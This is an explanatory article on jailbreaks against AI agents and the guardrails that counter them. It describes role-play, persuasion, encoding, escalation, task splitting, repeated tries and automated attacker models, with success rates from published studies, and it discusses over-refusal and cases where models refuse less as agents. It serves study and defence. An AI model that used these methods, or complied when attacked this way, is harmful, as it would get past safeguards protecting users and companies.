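# Security Guardrails Against Jailbreaking in Agentic Workflows

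## What are jailbreaks, agents and guardrails?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model, or a system built on one, to produce output or take action that an explicit safety rule prohibits. In a chatbot the result is text, such as working instructions for a crime. Companies now also connect models to tools that let the models run programs, browse websites and send messages, so jailbreaking these systems can lead to harmful actions. A guardrail is any mechanism, inside or outside the model, that prevents or limits prohibited behaviour. Some guardrails are trained into the model, and others are ordinary computer security measures, such as using an account that cannot open certain files.

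### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given everything before it. Training on large amounts of text teaches it to continue text plausibly. That alone doesn't teach it to reliably refuse a request for help with a burglary, so developers add this behavior afterwards.

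The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with the answers they want, including harmful prompts paired with refusals, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each token of those answers more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when refusals make up about 5% of the training data, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

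*RISA* (2026) reviews other methods, which learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a second model. Developers can also have a model criticise and revise its own answers, then train it on the revisions.

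Training changes the probabilities of a model's responses rather than giving it a list of forbidden requests to consult, and the model picks up cues that its developers never meant to teach. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?", a harmless question that a model may refuse because it contains the word "shoot". Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such mistakes to the harmful prompts in the training data, which also contain plenty of harmless wording. The model learns to treat some of that wording as a signal to refuse. Many jailbreak techniques exploit the opposite failure, in which a harmful request is worded so that it does not trigger a refusal.

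Changing the training method does not clearly fix this. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. No method produced refusal that met all three of their goals, which were that it should not depend on a few fragile components, should not reduce general ability, and should be correctable by developers with small edits. The details may not carry over to the leading commercial models, which are far larger, but it seems right to warn, as Nguyen and colleagues do, against treating trained refusal as a solved, reliable defence where security is critical.

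### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the term has not settled, but the loop is fairly standard. Bolin (2026) describes the version inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

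The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a command, a search or a payment. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The full record of the run, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called the trajectory.

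The model executes nothing itself. It writes a request and the harness acts on it, so other software can intervene between the two steps, which is useful for defence. Defence is harder because the model receives all its input as one long text. In Codex, each item in that text has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system through developer and user to assistant. The ranking works only to the extent that the model follows it. In 2026 research summarised by the software developer Simon Willison, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models do not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted text.

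### A support ticket, step by step

Suppose a company runs an IT-support agent that can read tickets, search the staff handbook, run commands on four named servers and send email. Its written rules forbid it from copying or revealing passwords, switching off security logging, or accessing any other server. An employee files a ticket because the nightly sales report has not arrived since Monday.

1. The harness puts the company's rules, the tool descriptions and the ticket into a prompt.
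2. The model plans to check the reporting server first, and issues a tool call for that server's recent errors.
3. The result comes back: the disk is full of old log files.
4. The model searches the handbook and finds the page on how long to keep logs.
5. It issues a call to archive the older logs, then another to restart the report. Both succeed.
6. It emails the employee, saves a note to its memory that this server fills up every few months, and closes the ticket.

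This is an agentic workflow, a multi-step task that one or more agents carry out with their tools, memory and rules. Nothing went wrong in it, but a jailbreak could have entered at nearly every step. An employee could write a ticket that disguises a forbidden request as an allowed one. Anyone who can edit the handbook page can put text in front of the model, and the error log may contain text that strangers typed into the company's website. A note planted in the agent's memory could stay there for weeks and then affect a different ticket. If a second agent, such as one that handles purchasing, also files tickets, an attacker who has jailbroken that agent can send requests through it.

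Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences and listed the same entry points: user prompts, retrieved content, memory, tool outputs and messages between agents. They separate the entry point from the attacker's objective, two things that are often confused in this field.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page, as if its user had given them. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The two overlap, and Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or agent and so induces something prohibited.

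If someone hides a line in the handbook page from step 4 that makes the agent recommend one brand of laptop in its emails, that is an injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids it. If the hidden line makes the agent email out a password file, the injection is also a jailbreak. An employee who uses a ticket to persuade the agent to send the file has jailbroken it without an injection.

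Under this rule, if the company had forgotten to forbid copying passwords and the model had not been trained against it, the theft would be just as bad but would no longer count as a jailbreak. The rule still gives a usable boundary, though other bodies draw the line elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum counts a user's direct attack on a system's instructions as prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, in effect does the same. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's definition covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A statistic about "prompt injection" may therefore include many jailbreaks.

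### Who is attacking whom

The main threat model for jailbreaks (the assumption about who attacks and with what means) is a user who wants to misuse the agent. In the example, the user is an employee, or someone with an employee's stolen login, who wants the agent to fetch passwords. If the agent refuses, the user can rephrase the request or split the task into innocent-looking parts. The user normally cannot change the company's instructions, the model's parameters or the servers it runs on. Mia and colleagues call this user a black-box adversary, and they also consider a stronger adversary who can see inside the model.

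In the other threat model, an outsider attacks an honest user. The outsider controls only some of the material that the agent will read.

A defence that works against one attacker can be useless against the other. Asking the user to approve each risky step helps an honest user catch a hijacked agent, but a malicious user will approve them all. Suspending the account makes sense when the user is malicious but would punish an honest user whose agent was hijacked. Intent is also harder to judge when the user may be the attacker, because much of what an agent does is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a request for a list of every account with administrator rights could be part of a routine audit or the first step in a theft.

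The literature does not always distinguish users who misuse an agent from outsiders who attack it. The Frontier Model Forum does, by excluding malicious actors who use agents for cyberattacks, so its advice fits attacks by outsiders better than misuse by users. Anthropic's report on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 lists malicious use of coding and computer-use agents separately from robustness to prompt injection.

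### Where guardrails sit

A guardrail can act at five positions around the agent.

| Position | What it does | In the IT-support agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refuses, through training | Declines to copy a password file | Requests in unfamiliar wording |
| Input | Screens text before the model reads it | Flags a suspicious ticket or handbook page | Harm spread over several harmless-looking messages |
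| Action | Checks or limits each tool call | Stops a command aimed at a fifth server | Permitted commands that serve a harmful end |
| Output | Screens the answer before it leaves | Holds back an email that contains a password | Whatever earlier commands already did |
| Account | Watches a user's activity across sessions | Locks a login after repeated attempts | The first success, and users with several accounts |

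Input and output guardrails usually use a classifier, a separate and typically smaller system that labels inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or prohibited. A guard model is a classifier that is itself a language model, trained to judge another model's messages or actions. Both make probabilistic judgments and are sometimes wrong. Action guardrails can be firmer. If the company in the example gives the agent no login for any fifth server, no wording will get the agent in. This applies least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires.

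OWASP's advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, follows from this difference. OWASP recommends assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and constraining what the model may do and where its output may go. But firm guardrails also have gaps, which can be easy to overlook. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex (a closed-off environment that restricts access to files and the network) covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails.

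Filtering the final answer also gives less protection with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot produces only text, so the filter covers everything that could do harm. In the ticket example, the agent could switch off the security log and then write a polite final email. Mia and colleagues make the general point that a safe final response does not guarantee safe planning, memory or tool use.

Developers therefore layer guardrails. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the International AI Safety Report compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. A second layer adds less protection when it misses the same attacks as the first. Two guardrails that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were unrelated, but they could still miss one in ten if the same disguise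 fools both.

### The two basic measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks or harmful tasks that succeed under a stated scoring rule. False positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or actions that a guardrail blocks.

A company can reduce either the false positive rate or the attack success rate to zero if it ignores the other. Having no guardrail produces no false positives, and blocking every request stops every attack. Two of the defences that Mia and colleagues tried on small models blocked every harmful request from a standard test set, but also refused every harmless one. A guardrail that blocked nine in ten requests at random would have an attack success rate of only 10%, but a false positive rate of 90%. Less extreme trade-offs are common. Anthropic reports that on cyber-related tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much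 more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more harmless ones.

Even a small false positive rate matters because attacks are rare. Suppose the IT-support agent receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 10 are malicious, and its guardrail has an attack success rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 2%. The guardrail stops 9 attacks and blocks about 200 legitimate requests, so more than 95% of its alarms are false. Staff who see so many false alarms will be tempted to switch the guardrail off.

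Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates usually measure the share of goals met, not the share of attempts that succeeded. If one try at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They chose 392 because a well-known study had allowed its own method that many tries per goal and then compared the result with a rival method's single try. The rate over many tries is arguably the relevant one for an agent whose users can keep trying, but only if the tester reports the number of tries.

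A person or an automated system must also judge which attacks succeeded, and the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. However, the judge mistakes failed attacks for successes more often with one model. That model's measured attack success rate is 60% and the other's is 46%, a difference caused entirely by the judge's errors.

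Test results also depend on which attacks are used. A guardrail that stops a fixed list of old attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts to beat that particular defence. The average reveals little about how much each jailbreak unlocks. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of prohibited behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a specific task, and a test that only counts successes does not distinguish between them.

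## How do the common jailbreak techniques work?

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model first learned from, so the model can understand harmful requests in some forms that it never learned to refuse.

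Wei and colleagues tried 30 attacks on two leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. One attack got the model to open its answer in a compliant tone, after which a refusal would be unlikely to follow. It worked on 7 of the 32 requests with GPT-4, but on only 2 when a plain greeting replaced the compliant opening. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea of competing objectives. Combinations of simple attacks worked much better than single ones, and the strongest succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. For every request, at least one attack succeeded against each model.

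The evidence for both causes is indirect, since Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for failure as poorly understood. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents may also be vulnerable because models fail to separate instructions from the material they work on. This explains prompt injection well, but it explains less about users who openly ask for something prohibited, because users are entitled to give instructions and the problem is what they request. The two causes from 2023 are still the best starting point, though they fit some techniques much better than others.

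### Role-play, persuasion and false authority

In a role-play attack, the user asks the model to play a character or write a story in which the prohibited material would seem to belong. In a persuasion attack, the user gives a reason, such as teaching or research, that would make the material acceptable. Both fit the pattern of competing objectives, because training has rewarded the model for helping novelists and students, whose requests resemble the attacker's.

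Developers can train against a particular version of this. A popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

Both techniques can still work on newer models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model released in 2025, with 50 harmful requests. None succeeded when asked once and plainly, but 25 succeeded with a science-fiction framing, and 18 succeeded in at least one of five persuasive versions.

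A false claim of authorisation is a special kind of persuasion in which the user claims to hold a job or permission that would make the request legitimate. In the IT-support example, someone who asks for a list of administrator accounts might claim to be an auditor. Neither of the two causes fully explains this case. Even a model with flawless safety training would have to guess whether the claim is true, because it has only the ticket to work from. The company can check the claim against its own records.

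It is less clear how much such claims help an attacker. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested combinations of techniques on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and adding an expert persona raised that to two. A different pair of techniques succeeded in five categories, and adding the persona did not change that number. The study is small, and its headline rise from 14.3% to 71.4% represents an increase from one category to five. Still, its results agree with Wei and colleagues' finding that weak techniques can be strong together. Shida and colleagues think the combination overloads the model's process for keeping track of its rules, but their experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that safety training never covered the combination.

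### Disguised and encoded requests

An attacker can also hide what the request is about. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui et al., 2025) distinguishes disguised wording, such as metaphor and implication, from small changes to the text, such as synonyms or meaningless extra characters. Encoding turns the whole request into a cipher or a rarely used language.

Encoding is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits. Models learn Base64 from the web, but safety training probably contains few refusals of Base64 requests. The attack worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 but 3% with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the weaker model could not make sense of the text. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models would have more such gaps in their safety training unless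 that training broadened as fast as their abilities.

Later evidence from Anthropic supports part of that warning. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five Claude models and measured how well the models then answered multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Transcripts from one of the tests showed that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. These results measure accuracy, not how often a model agrees to do harm, but they show that a cipher no longer makes a strong model much less useful to an attacker, at least for answering questions. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, however, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version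 of Opus 4.6 by about 40%.

Encoding also creates a problem for any separate filter, which cannot flag harmful text if it cannot read the cipher. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. In Anthropic's tests, most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past the company's deployed classifiers, but the strongest automated attack usually did and reduced the models' accuracy only slightly.

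Tests of jailbreaks in rare languages can easily mislead. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four less common languages and tried them on three small models. The success rate was 96% when any answer without the usual refusal phrases counted as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. They also read 50 answers from one of the models, and 31 were only translations of the request back into English. These results don't show that larger models are safe, because the small ones, like GPT-3.5 Turbo, may have understood too little to give dangerous answers.

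### Many examples and long reasoning

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. An attacker exploits this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asking a harmful question of their own. This may work because the model's tendency to continue the pattern competes with its tendency to refuse, and because safety training contains few prompts of this kind.

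In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one request in 50 succeeded with 20 such examples on Qwen3-8B, and none did on the older Llama 2. This is a weak test, because the technique depends on the number of examples and current models accept prompts long enough for hundreds.

Some jailbreaks exploit reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Mia and colleagues describe an attack that surrounds a harmful request with a long stretch of harmless reasoning, which makes refusal less likely. The added reasoning may dilute the request, making it too small a part of everything the model takes into account. The evidence covers only text-based reasoning models on one set of harmful requests. Reasoning can also help the defence, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. The effect seems to depend on what the reasoning is about,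 which an attacker can influence.

### Why retries matter

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that refuses 98% of the time (*p* = 2%), this chance passes 50% at the 35th try and reaches about 87% by the 100th.

Repeating a harmful request can get a model to answer it without any jailbreak technique. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, and repeated each one word for word 100 times. The answers varied because the model picks its words partly at random. None of the requests succeeded on a single try. Over 100 tries, half of them produced at least one answer that a judge model classified as harmful, though an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. These rates come from an old, small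 model, but retrying can work on any model that refuses only most of the time.

The formula is only a rough guide, because tries are rarely independent and requests are not equally hard. Suppose that half of all requests have a 4% chance of success per try and the other half have none. The average is still 2%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded on about 49% of requests, not the 87% the formula predicts. Unequal difficulty always makes the overall success rate lower than the formula predicts. Repetition is useless if the developer has set the model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated refusals also limits *n*.

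The formula can also underestimate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next try. Errors by the judge also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of answers as harmful, about 63% of requests will appear to have succeeded after 100 tries each, even if none did.

### Gradual escalation and split tasks

In gradual escalation, the attacker opens with harmless questions and moves towards the prohibited request over several turns, building on the model's earlier answers. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this works because many safety mechanisms are most reliable when a single message states the harmful aim openly. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, in which the unfamiliar element is the length of the conversation. Competing objectives may also contribute, because a sudden refusal fits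 badly with the help the model has already given.

Reported success rates for escalation are high but hard to interpret. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn. However, five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, so the comparison alone does not show that escalation works better than repeated attempts.

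Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of escalation from the effect of extra tries more carefully. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 exchanges and then with at most 10, no fresh starts and no more than three retries per turn. On GPT-4o, the success rate of one attack that depends on switching between approaches fell from 65% to 31%. The success rate of Crescendo, a well-known escalation attack, did not fall. This is better evidence that escalation itself helps, since Crescendo did not need the extra tries. When they swapped parts between attacks, the largest differences came from how an attack wrote its next message, and the two best attacks both wrote each message in response to the model's last reply.

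An attacker can also split a prohibited task into requests that each look innocent. An employee who wants a colleague's private files might ask the IT-support agent, in separate tickets, where the backups are, how to restore one and how to send a large file. Each question, taken alone, deserves an answer. The two causes do not explain much here, because better safety training would help only if the model could see all the requests together. The model lacks information, as it does when someone falsely claims to be an auditor.

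Mia and colleagues used an agent built on small models to test an attack that splits tasks and adapts after each result. The share of the agent's plans that a judge marked unsafe rose from 26% to 91%. The share of harmful final answers fell from 13% to 12%, so anyone checking only the answers would have concluded that the attack had failed.

### Automated search

All of the techniques so far can be the work of a person typing. Attackers can also automate the search for a prompt that works. Mao and colleagues write the problem as

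*x*\* = argmaxₓ P(M(*x*) = *y*),

where M is the model, *y* is the output that the attacker wants and *x*\* is the input that makes this output most probable. The methods differ in how they search for *x*\*.

Gradient-based attacks use the model's parameters to calculate which changes to the input would make the wanted output more probable. The attacker repeats this calculation many times to build a short string, called a suffix, and adds it to the request. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, dates from 2023. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to catch with a filter that flags improbable text. Other methods evolve readable prompts without gradients, keeping the versions that work best and recombining them.

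The method that matters most for ordinary users is probably using a second language model, the attacker, to read each refusal and write a better prompt. The attacker needs no access to the target's parameters. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models a written instruction to jailbreak another model, then let them work without further guidance. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, pursuing 70 harmful requests. The attackers relied mostly on flattery and on educational or hypothetical framing, largely following tactics in that instruction.

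The most often quoted figure from this work, a 97.14% success rate, means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the maximum harm score. It is not the chance that a given attack succeeds. Even counting the most harmful answer obtained by any of the four attackers, individual targets gave maximum-harm answers to anywhere from 2.86% of requests (Claude 4 Sonnet) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3). The conversations clearly made a difference, because when Hagendorff and colleagues put the same requests to the targets directly, no model gave a maximum-harm answer to more than about 4% of them.

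The attackers' results varied almost as much as the targets'. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B managed only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its tactics to the model it was attacking and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop once it had succeeded, and at times refused to go on. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend that developers train models not to act as attackers, as well as to resist attack.

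Hagendorff and colleagues call jailbreaking by this method "inexpensive" and accessible to non-experts. They showed that it requires less skill and labour, since one instruction replaced a team of people writing prompts, but they give no price per successful attack. The experiment took 2,520 conversations, and only about 2% to 8% of individual replies reached the maximum score, depending on the category of harm. An attacker would still have to pay for many failed attempts, although these could run unattended.

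### Transfer between models

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker developed it on. Anyone can therefore download an open model, search for attacks on it in private, and then try them on a commercial model. The company that runs the commercial model sees only the final attempts.

An exact attack string that works on one model may not work on another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient became well known partly because some of its suffixes worked on models whose parameters the attacker could not see. Mia and colleagues report that such transfer weakens when the second model has a different architecture, divides text into tokens differently or has had stronger safety training. Readable prompts can also fail to transfer. The role-play prompt that worked on GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3. Attacks also don't necessarily become weaker or stronger as models improve.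 The same role-play prompt worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, while the Base64 attack worked better on GPT-4.

Jailbreak strategies transfer between models better than exact prompts do. Wei and colleagues noted that the same principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, even where the prompts needed rewording, and attributed this to how developers train models. Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts of two existing attacks into a new one, which outperformed both on 19 of 21 models from several companies. An attacker model makes such transfer easy because it can reword the same strategy for each target. Blocking a known jailbreak prompt therefore gives limited protection, since attackers can still use the same strategy in a new prompt.

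### Which older attacks still work?

Two of the 2026 studies tried the same five attacks from 2023 on newer models. Each study used 50 harmful requests.

| Attack from 2023 | Principle | Success on Qwen3-8B, Nguyen and colleagues | Success on Llama-3.1-8B, Mia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts | 46% | 76% |
| DeepInception | Nests the request in fiction | 50% | 42% |
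| PAIR | Attacker model refines the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Gradient-based suffix | 28% | 0% |
| In-context attack | Examples of compliance | 2% | 2% |

The studies used different judges and settings, so small differences between the columns mean little. Attacks in readable language still work fairly well on both models. The gradient-based suffix worked on one model and failed completely on the other, and a short list of examples hardly worked on either. One cipher attack still succeeded on 40% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B.

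Both models are small, and Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, so these figures probably overstate the danger to the leading commercial models. For example, under the stricter limits and with three judges required to agree, Crescendo, an attack first described in 2024, succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o and 18.3% with GPT-5. An attack that plans several different approaches succeeded on 25.2% with GPT-5. OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitoring around GPT-5, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results for commercial models may reflect such safeguards as well as the model's own training.

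## Why do models that refuse in chat comply when they act as agents?

In 2024 two research groups connected well-known chat models to tools and found that the models often carried out harmful tasks they refused to help with in conversation. The most likely reason is that developers had taught refusal mainly through short chat exchanges. An agent's prompt looks very different because it also contains tool descriptions, web pages and a record of past actions. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, and the software around the model can make the problem worse.

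The gap has since narrowed for some models. In a 2026 rerun of one of those tests, the most cautious models completed few openly malicious tasks. Many models still do badly when each step looks legitimate and the harm is clear only from several steps together.

### The first experiments

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024), a test set from the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, measures whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks for a malicious user. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. Each task needs two to eight tools, usually in a particular order. In one, the agent has to find a forger online and order a fake passport by email. The tools are simulated, so no email is sent. Every task also has a harmless version, which for the passport task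 is reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

Each task comes with a checklist, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email contains a request for a passport. The harm score is the average share of the checklist that the agent satisfies. An agent that agrees to the task but carries it out badly scores low, so a jailbreak that makes the model incoherent does not look like a success.

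Many models carried out harmful tasks without a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% and scored 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. Andriushchenko and colleagues then added a jailbreak template from chatbot research, with small changes to suit tool calls. The template raised GPT-4o's harm score to 72.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 68.7%. It removed most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals with little effect on its competence: the jailbroken model scored 81.9% on the tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. The tasks are fairly easy, though, so a high score does not mean an agent could carry out a serious crime in the real world.

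To compare agents with chatbots, the researchers also rewrote some of the tasks as chat requests that need only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. The percentages all fit a sample of 44 requests per model, which would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet's difference three requests. With the template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% in chat but only 29.5% as an agent. The researchers had tuned the template mainly on one of their agent tasks, which may explain part of this larger gap. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused more often as an agent than in chat when they used the template.

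*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025) found a bigger gap. Its test set, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent, each paired with a chat version. In 47 tasks, the agent has to write harmful content and send or post it. The other 53 involve harmful sequences of actions, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. Most tasks run on imitation websites. The attack success rate here is the share of tasks the agent attempts, whether or not it completes them.

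When asked plainly, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Kumar and colleagues then tried four attacks from chatbot research on the tasks that each agent had refused. For each task, at least one attack worked on GPT-4o, which is the source of the often quoted 100% figure. The most effective attack was rewriting the requests by hand, which raised the share of tasks attempted to 98% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that had attempted only 13% when asked plainly.

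GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the largest gaps between chat and browser, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 had the smallest. When asked plainly as browser agents, Claude 3 Opus attempted only 11% of the tasks and Llama 3.1 only 10%. The combined attacks raised these rates to 41% and 75%, so a model that refuses plain requests as an agent may still be easy to jailbreak.

GPT-4o's gap also differs between the two studies, at 23 percentage points in refusals on AgentHarm and 62 in attempts on BrowserART. The studies used different tasks and different software. AgentHarm runs a simple loop that feeds tool results back to the model, while BrowserART uses a full browser agent. Kumar and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, giving models the browser version of each task and some dummy tools but no browser. The models refused about as reliably as in chat, so the rewording of the requests or the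 presence of tools alone probably did not cause the large gap on BrowserART.

### Taking a browser agent apart

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by starting with a plain chat model and adding the parts of a browser agent one at a time. They used GPT-4o and OpenHands, the same open-source agent software as Kumar and colleagues. They gave each version 10 harmful requests, three times each, and counted how often the model refused and stopped.

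| Version | Runs refused outright |
|---|---|
| Chat model | 30 of 30 |
| Chat model with the user's goal also in the system prompt | 28 of 30 |
| The same, planning all its actions at once | 25 of 30 |
| The same, but choosing one action at a time | 22 of 30 |
| Complete agent, which also sees web pages and its own past actions | 16 of 30 |

The system prompt is the text at the top of the model's input, where developers normally put their instructions. OpenHands has a model paraphrase the user's goal, then puts the paraphrase in the system prompt so that the agent does not lose track of the goal during a long task. When Chiang and colleagues used the user's own words instead, outright refusals rose from 16 to 20, perhaps because the paraphrase had made some requests sound more innocent. The number of runs that completed the harmful task stayed at 10.

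The overall drop from 30 refusals to 16 is large enough to take seriously, but the effects of the individual steps are much less certain. Moving the goal changed the result in only two runs, and three runs of the same request are not independent. The parts also interact. When the goal was not in the system prompt, GPT-4o refused every time, whether it had to plan all its actions at once or choose them one by one. The experiment therefore does not cleanly separate how much each part contributed to the drop, and it covers only one model in one piece of software.

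Chiang and colleagues also tested the complete agent on real websites instead of imitations. It refused outright in only 3 of 30 runs, but it completed the harmful task in just 1 because the real pages were too complicated for it. Agents have become much better at using websites since then, so developers should not rely on an agent's lack of skill to prevent harm.

### Which explanations hold up?

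The gap in safety training explains the most, although the evidence is indirect. Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training used fairly short inputs and included few browser tasks. They also infer that developers had already trained refusal on tool calls, because the models consistently refused when given dummy tools. If so, refusal weakened only in the format that training did not cover. The companies do not publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check this. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and likewise concluded that a model's safety training does not fully transfer to agents.

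Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, make the stronger claim that access to tools is itself a main cause of unsafe behaviour. They gave two open models a rule against transferring more than $1,000 at a time and then asked for larger transfers. With a transfer tool, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rule in up to 85% of cases, depending on how they framed the request. Without the tool, it never gave advice that broke the rule, but Mistral 7B, the other model, did in up to 18% of cases. The two conditions measure different things, because a model without a transfer tool can advise a forbidden transfer but cannot make one. The models are also older and the requests were ordinary, so the experiment provides little evidence about jailbreaks of current models.

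The position of the goal probably matters less alone than in combination with other factors. A model that has learned to prioritize the system prompt may treat a harmful goal there as a developer instruction. That would fit the results of Chiang and colleagues, but two runs out of 30 are weak evidence. Position is also the easiest cause to remove, since the harness can keep the user's request in the user's part of the prompt.

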